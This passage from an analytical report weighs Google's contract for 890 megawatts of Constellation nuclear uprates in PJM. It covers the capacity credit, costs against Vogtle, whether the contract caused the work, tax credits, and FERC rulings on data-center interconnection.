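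The credit could be lower at Byron and Braidwood. Constellation asked PJM for the right to send out another 218 megawatts of energy from those plants but requested only 101 megawatts of added capacity rights. If the turbine project there counts for 101 megawatts instead of 158, the credit for the whole deal falls to about 790 megawatts. Constellation may already hold unused capacity rights, in which case the credit would not fall.

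Spreading the added capacity across 11 reactors also changes how much power the grid loses in a shutdown. When a Vogtle reactor shuts down, the grid loses all 1,100 megawatts, while a shutdown at one of the uprated reactors removes an average of 81 of Google's 890 megawatts. But the uprates also make each reactor's shutdown larger. Losing one Limerick reactor would take about 1,330 megawatts off the grid instead of 1,160, and PJM has to keep enough plants in reserve to cover that.

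### A shorter life and an earlier start

The uprates can last only as long as the old reactors do. If the NRC lets all of them run for 80 years, the added capacity will have about 31 years left on average at the start of 2033, weighted by each reactor's estimated gain. Without more renewals, the average is about 11 years. A new reactor starts with a 40-year license and could also reach 80 years, so it might produce three times as much electricity over its life as the uprates.

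The uprates' earlier start makes up for some of this. Vogtle's first new reactor entered service in 2023, ten years after crews poured its foundation. Suppose a developer ordered a similar reactor now and finished it at the start of 2038, five years after the last of Google's uprates. The uprates would already have produced at least 36 million megawatt-hours, and the new reactor would not catch up until the late 2050s. The uprates are therefore more useful than a new reactor for a grid that is short of power in the 2030s, though a poor substitute for a new reactor in the 2070s.

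### Cost per kilowatt

Constellation's $4.3 billion comes to about $4,800 for each added kilowatt. The two Vogtle reactors cost about $35 billion, or $16,000 per kilowatt, including interest during a long construction period. Without interest, they cost about $11,000 per kilowatt, which is the fairer comparison because Constellation's figure appears to cover only the work itself.

Financing adds to the cost after construction as well. If investors require a 7 percent return, paying for the uprates over 31 years would cost about $47 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $95 for a Vogtle reactor over 80 years. Neither figure includes fuel or operating costs. If no reactor got another license renewal, the cost of the uprates would rise to about $80, still less than Vogtle's.

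Without a return for investors, Vogtle would be slightly cheaper than the uprates, at $17 per megawatt-hour against $19. But that calculation gives electricity delivered in 2110 the same present value as electricity delivered in 2035, which no investor would accept.

The more serious weakness in the comparison is that it uses the budget for the uprates but the final cost of Vogtle, whose owners originally expected to spend about $14 billion, or $6,400 per kilowatt. Uprates can also go over budget. At Monticello in Minnesota, the cost of a combined uprate and life-extension project rose 108 percent, from about $320 million to $665 million, for a gain of 71 megawatts. Google's uprates would have to go over budget by almost 130 percent to cost as much per kilowatt as Vogtle did.

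A failed uprate can also close an existing reactor, which a failed project to build a new one would not do. In February 2013 Duke Energy wrote off Crystal River in Florida after engineering work for an uprate damaged the concrete containment, according to World Nuclear News' *Go-slow on new US capacity*. Nothing in Constellation's plans suggests similar damage is likely.

Uprates are also a limited resource. The New York Times article that Miller quotes equates the 6,000 to 8,000 megawatts available nationwide with six to eight giant reactors. Once owners have used that up, further growth has to come from elsewhere. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* argues that the country still needs to build and restart reactors.

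### What Constellation had planned before Google signed

The added megawatts are physically new, since the plants can't produce them today. Whether Google's contract caused the uprates depends on what Constellation would have done without it, which differs from plant to plant.

| Uprates | Added output (MWe) | Status before October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines at Braidwood and Byron | 158 | Constellation committed to the project in 2023 and began work in 2026 |
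| LaSalle, Quad Cities and Salem | about 390 | Owners requested grid connections for LaSalle and Salem in 2025 but announced no commitment to build |
| Limerick | 343 | Constellation announced the plan in 2025 and was looking for customers |

The turbine project is the clearest evidence that the contract was not necessary. When Constellation announced the project in February 2023, it said it "will invest" $800 million and did not make the work depend on finding a customer. Dominguez called the projects "a direct result of state and federal policies." If the deal includes all 158 megawatts, about 18 percent of the 890, Google is paying for electricity that Constellation had already decided to produce.

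Limerick is evidence for the other side, because Constellation was still "working to secure customer commitments" for that uprate in July 2025. This could have been a bargaining position, but Constellation had not said the same about the turbine project, and Limerick's uprate is much larger and more difficult. The plant therefore probably did need a long-term buyer for the uprate.

Amazon, Meta and Walmart have all signed contracts that support uprates at other Constellation plants, and one of them might have bought Limerick's output if Google hadn't. Google's contract may have had more effect on when the work would start and who would get the power than on whether the work would ever happen.

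The connection requests for the remaining 390 megawatts show that Constellation and PSEG were preparing well before the deal, but not that they would have spent the money without it. A place in PJM's study is cheap compared with a new turbine, and an owner can withdraw.

### The uprates Exelon cancelled in 2013

Earlier plans for these plants show how easily an owner can abandon an uprate after announcing it. In 2009 Exelon, which then held Constellation's stakes in the plants, started a program of uprates. Electricity Forum's *Exelon power uprate equal to new nuclear station* made the same comparison in its headline that Google makes now. World Nuclear News' *Uprates help Exelon meet emission targets* reported that Exelon planned to add more than 400 MWe by 2014 and another 900 MWe through extended power uprates, which would take until at least 2015 because they needed so much time and capital.

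On June 5, 2013, Exelon cancelled the extended power uprates at LaSalle and Limerick, which it had already deferred. Exelon's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, gives only "market conditions" as the reason and estimates a charge of about $100 million, including the cost of ending contracts early. According to World Nuclear News, the cancelled uprates would have added 370 MWe across the four reactors. The uprates now planned at the same two plants would add roughly 600 MWe.

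Northey (2013), in *Exelon blames 'subsidized' wind, markets for derailing nuclear projects*, reported that Exelon blamed the market's problems on weak demand and competition from subsidized wind farms. McMahon, in *Cheap Gas Spurred Exelon To Cancel Nuclear Upgrades, Exec Says*, reported that an Exelon executive named Swaminathan instead blamed cheap natural gas. All three factors kept electricity prices low.

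Low prices hurt these projects badly because, as Exelon spokesman Paul Elsberg explained, extended power uprates are large investments "with paybacks toward the end of plant life." An owner who sells at market prices must spend the money upfront and then hope that prices stay high for decades. A 20-year contract removes much of that risk, which is the best argument that Google's contract matters.

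Low prices did not stop every uprate, however. Exelon went ahead with an extended power uprate at Peach Bottom. According to the NRC, the company planned to add about 140 MWe to each reactor during outages in 2014 and 2015. Peach Bottom's application was already under review when Exelon cancelled the others, so the company had probably spent more on it and had less to gain by stopping.

Prices are far higher now than in 2013, which makes it more likely that Constellation would have gone ahead at LaSalle or Salem without a contract. But the company has already been through one price collapse and would have reason to fear another. Google's contract was probably decisive at Limerick, probably did not affect the decision to replace the turbines, and may have been decisive at the other three plants.

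### Tax credits for added nuclear output

Federal taxpayers may cover part of the cost. In 2023 Constellation said that the 45Y tax credit for new carbon-free electricity "helps make these investments economic." The credit covers capacity added to existing plants as well as new plants. It pays about $30 per megawatt-hour for ten years if the owner meets wage and apprenticeship rules. When Congress cut back credits for wind and solar in July 2025, it kept the full credit for nuclear projects that start construction by the end of 2033, with restrictions on some foreign suppliers.

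If all 890 megawatts qualified, the credit would be worth

7.25 million MWh × $30 × 10 years = about $2.2 billion

That is half of the construction cost, or a little over a third after allowing for a 7 percent return. An owner can instead take a credit for the investment, usually 30 percent, which would be about $1.3 billion here. It can't claim both for the same project.

The credits weaken the case that Google's contract was essential, because Constellation could have claimed them whoever bought the power. Peterson Corio says that other grid customers won't bear any of the uprates' costs, but doesn't mention taxpayers, who fund the credits and are largely the same people. The amount Constellation plans to claim is unknown.

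### Google's demand and the 2,700 megawatts

Google has not published a forecast of the demand its new data centers will add in PJM, so nobody outside the company can check whether 890 megawatts will cover it. The two contracts give some idea. Suppose the 3,590 megawatts Google has agreed to buy all serve new data centers:

added demand − added supply = 3,590 − 890 = 2,700 MW

PJM would then need another 2,700 megawatts from other new plants, or other customers would have less power to share. The gap is smaller if Google intends some of this power for data centers that are already running.

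Extra demand tightens the market. The contract for the 2,700 megawatts doesn't cause the gap, but it doesn't offset that demand either, because it covers existing plants. Constellation is right that the contract takes nothing off the grid, since those plants would still supply the same grid if Google had never signed it.

Google's 890 megawatts are less than 3 percent of the demand that PJM expects data centers and other large customers to add across its region by the early 2030s. PJM expects them to add 30 to 34 gigawatts, according to St. John's Canary Media article *PJM’s big new data center plan*.

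Dominguez argues that existing plants have to supply most of the early growth. He told investors in the summer that the economy would never get built if every data center had to wait for a new power plant, ANS reports.

PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the region's power markets for abuse and flaws, takes nearly the opposite view. It asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the wholesale power regulator, to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it has enough transmission and generating capacity to serve them reliably. NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026), a summary from New York's electric reliability council, says the monitor also called PJM's failure to enforce its existing rules unjust and unreasonable.

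FERC denied the complaint on March 23, 2026. It found that PJM must calculate how much capacity the region needs and identify any shortfall, but doesn't have to fix one, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. The commissioners added that the monitor had raised "very important issues" and that they were not judging how serious those issues were.

The complaint was not about Google's deal, but its standard is a useful test. Under that standard, the 2,700 megawatts would not justify connecting any new demand, while the uprates would justify connecting roughly 890 megawatts, and only as each one enters service between 2028 and 2032.

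The monitor has the better argument about peak demand. PJM's last capacity auction fell 6.8 gigawatts short, so its existing plants have no spare capacity on the hottest and coldest days. They do have some for most of the year, and Dominguez's approach could work if data centers cut their use during the peaks.

### Who else pays

Peterson Corio promises new capacity "at no cost to other ratepayers." This is probably true of the construction work, but Google deserves only part of the credit, because Constellation sells its power in a competitive market and has no captive customers to bill if a turbine costs too much. By contrast, regulators let Georgia Power charge its customers for much of the cost of the Vogtle reactors, including part of the overrun.

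Constellation says that a 2021 Illinois law saved Byron and Braidwood from closing early. The law had electricity customers, including households, support the plants when power prices were low. Google can now buy added output from the plants partly because of that support.

More supply should also help other customers by lowering market prices, but this may not happen soon. Capacity in PJM's June auction cost $16.4 billion, matching the record from the previous auction and about eight times what it cost a few years ago, St. John reports. PJM has capped prices in recent auctions. When a region is so short of capacity that the price is at the cap, another 845 megawatts makes blackouts less likely but doesn't lower anyone's bill. Only a larger addition or slower growth in demand would lower bills.

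Data centers can also require new transmission lines, which Google's contract with Constellation doesn't cover. Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reported in July that consumer advocates from five states had criticized FERC for not settling who pays for transmission upgrades. So "no cost to other ratepayers" can be true of the uprates but not of the data centers they serve.

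The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group in Illinois, wants states to close this gap and supports the POWER Act, a bill that would make data centers pay for enough clean energy to match their effect on the grid. Clara Summers, who manages the group's campaign on PJM, said in July that no state she knew of was completely prepared for the job. An uprate contract like Google's might partly satisfy such a law, depending on whether legislators counted nuclear power and work that an owner had already planned.

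Jennifer Walling, chief executive of the Illinois Environmental Council, told the Chicago Tribune that she was concerned about Google supporting nuclear power and gas instead of wind and solar, according to Miller. Google has also agreed to buy most of the output of a gas plant under construction in Decatur, Illinois. The council generally opposes nuclear power but has backed legislation that combined it with larger investments in renewables.

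Matching the uprates' yearly energy with solar farms in Illinois would take about 3,400 megawatts of panels, assuming they produce 24 percent of their maximum over a year. But PJM credits solar with only about a tenth of its capacity, because the grid is often shortest of power on winter mornings and evenings. The panels would count for about 340 megawatts, less than half as much as the uprates. Walling's objection is therefore stronger against the gas plant than against the uprates, unless Google would have paired the solar farms with a lot of storage.

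Labor leaders and local politicians were more enthusiastic. Pat Devaney of the Illinois AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, called the deal "responsible growth." State senator Sue Rezin, whose district surrounds Braidwood and LaSalle, welcomed the 4,200 construction jobs Illinois expects from it.

### PJM's "bring your own power" proposal

Google and Constellation presented their deal as a response to PJM's plan for new data centers. Three days after they announced the deal, FERC rejected most of that plan.

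In January, PJM's board proposed to let data centers bring their own new generation in return for a faster grid connection, and to cut off those that didn't before calling an emergency (PJM, 2026). The rules allowed uprates from the start. *US Power-Grid Plan Aims to Accelerate Data-Center Connections* (Malik, 2026) quotes a PJM filing under which a project could qualify if it would "increase the generation capability" of an existing plant. The aim was to stop data centers from diverting existing power from the grid, so Google's 890 megawatts would count but its 2,700 megawatts would not.

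Google helped develop the idea. In March it joined Amazon, Meta and others in sponsoring the Data Center Coalition's *Draft Problem / Opportunity Statement* (2026), a request that PJM work on a framework for customers who bring new generation. Large technology companies had also signed a White House pledge to protect other ratepayers. According to PJM (2026), they promised to build, bring or buy the generation they need and to pay for it whether or not they use the electricity.

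The version PJM's board sent to FERC in the summer would have worked in stages:

- PJM would list every large customer of at least 50 megawatts in a registry.
- A data center could meet its needs by signing a contract for new capacity, including capacity from an upgraded plant.
- From June 2027, one without enough new capacity would have to cut its use or switch to backup generators when supplies ran short.
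- States and utilities would decide how to carry out the cuts and who would pay for new plants.

PJM's *Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) emphasizes that data centers could still connect without bringing new capacity, and would have their power cut only in limited circumstances. Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* explains that a data center could contract for new capacity elsewhere in PJM instead of having a power plant next door. In States Newsroom's *New proposal from grid operator PJM* (2026), environmental groups in Virginia worried that the power cuts would lead data centers to run diesel generators more often.

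Under this plan, each megawatt of credited capacity would have protected roughly a megawatt of Google's data centers from the cuts. But the cuts were to begin in 2027, and the first uprate under Google's contract isn't due until 2028.

On October 9, FERC rejected PJM's plan for cutting off data centers, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It also rejected the rules for bringing new capacity, so no PJM rule now determines whether the uprates count as power that Google has brought. Every version of the plan accepted upgraded plants in principle, but a future rule could exclude work that an owner had already announced, such as the turbine project at Byron and Braidwood.

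FERC did approve one part of the January plan, a fast track under which PJM will consider up to ten large projects a year, with uprates eligible as well as new plants, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). Limerick, which PJM did not select in 2025, could be a candidate if it meets the entry requirements.

PJM had also planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of new capacity itself as a backstop. The lawyer Ben Duwve reported that FERC suspended that plan for five months on September 29, partly over how to divide the cost. By November the planned purchase had shrunk after utilities lowered their forecasts for data centers and other large customers, and analysts at Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces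 utility risks*.

That would be less than Google's uprates alone are due to add. Weak demand helped end earlier uprates at LaSalle and Limerick in 2013. If demand forecasts keep falling, other customers will have less reason to worry about Google's data centers, but Constellation will be more dependent on Google's contract to finish the work.

Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported that PJM tried again in November, proposing to study new data centers and new generation in a single one-year review. If FERC accepts the proposal, PJM's engineers could examine a Google data center and an uprate meant to supply it at the same time, and see how much of the data center's demand the uprate offsets.
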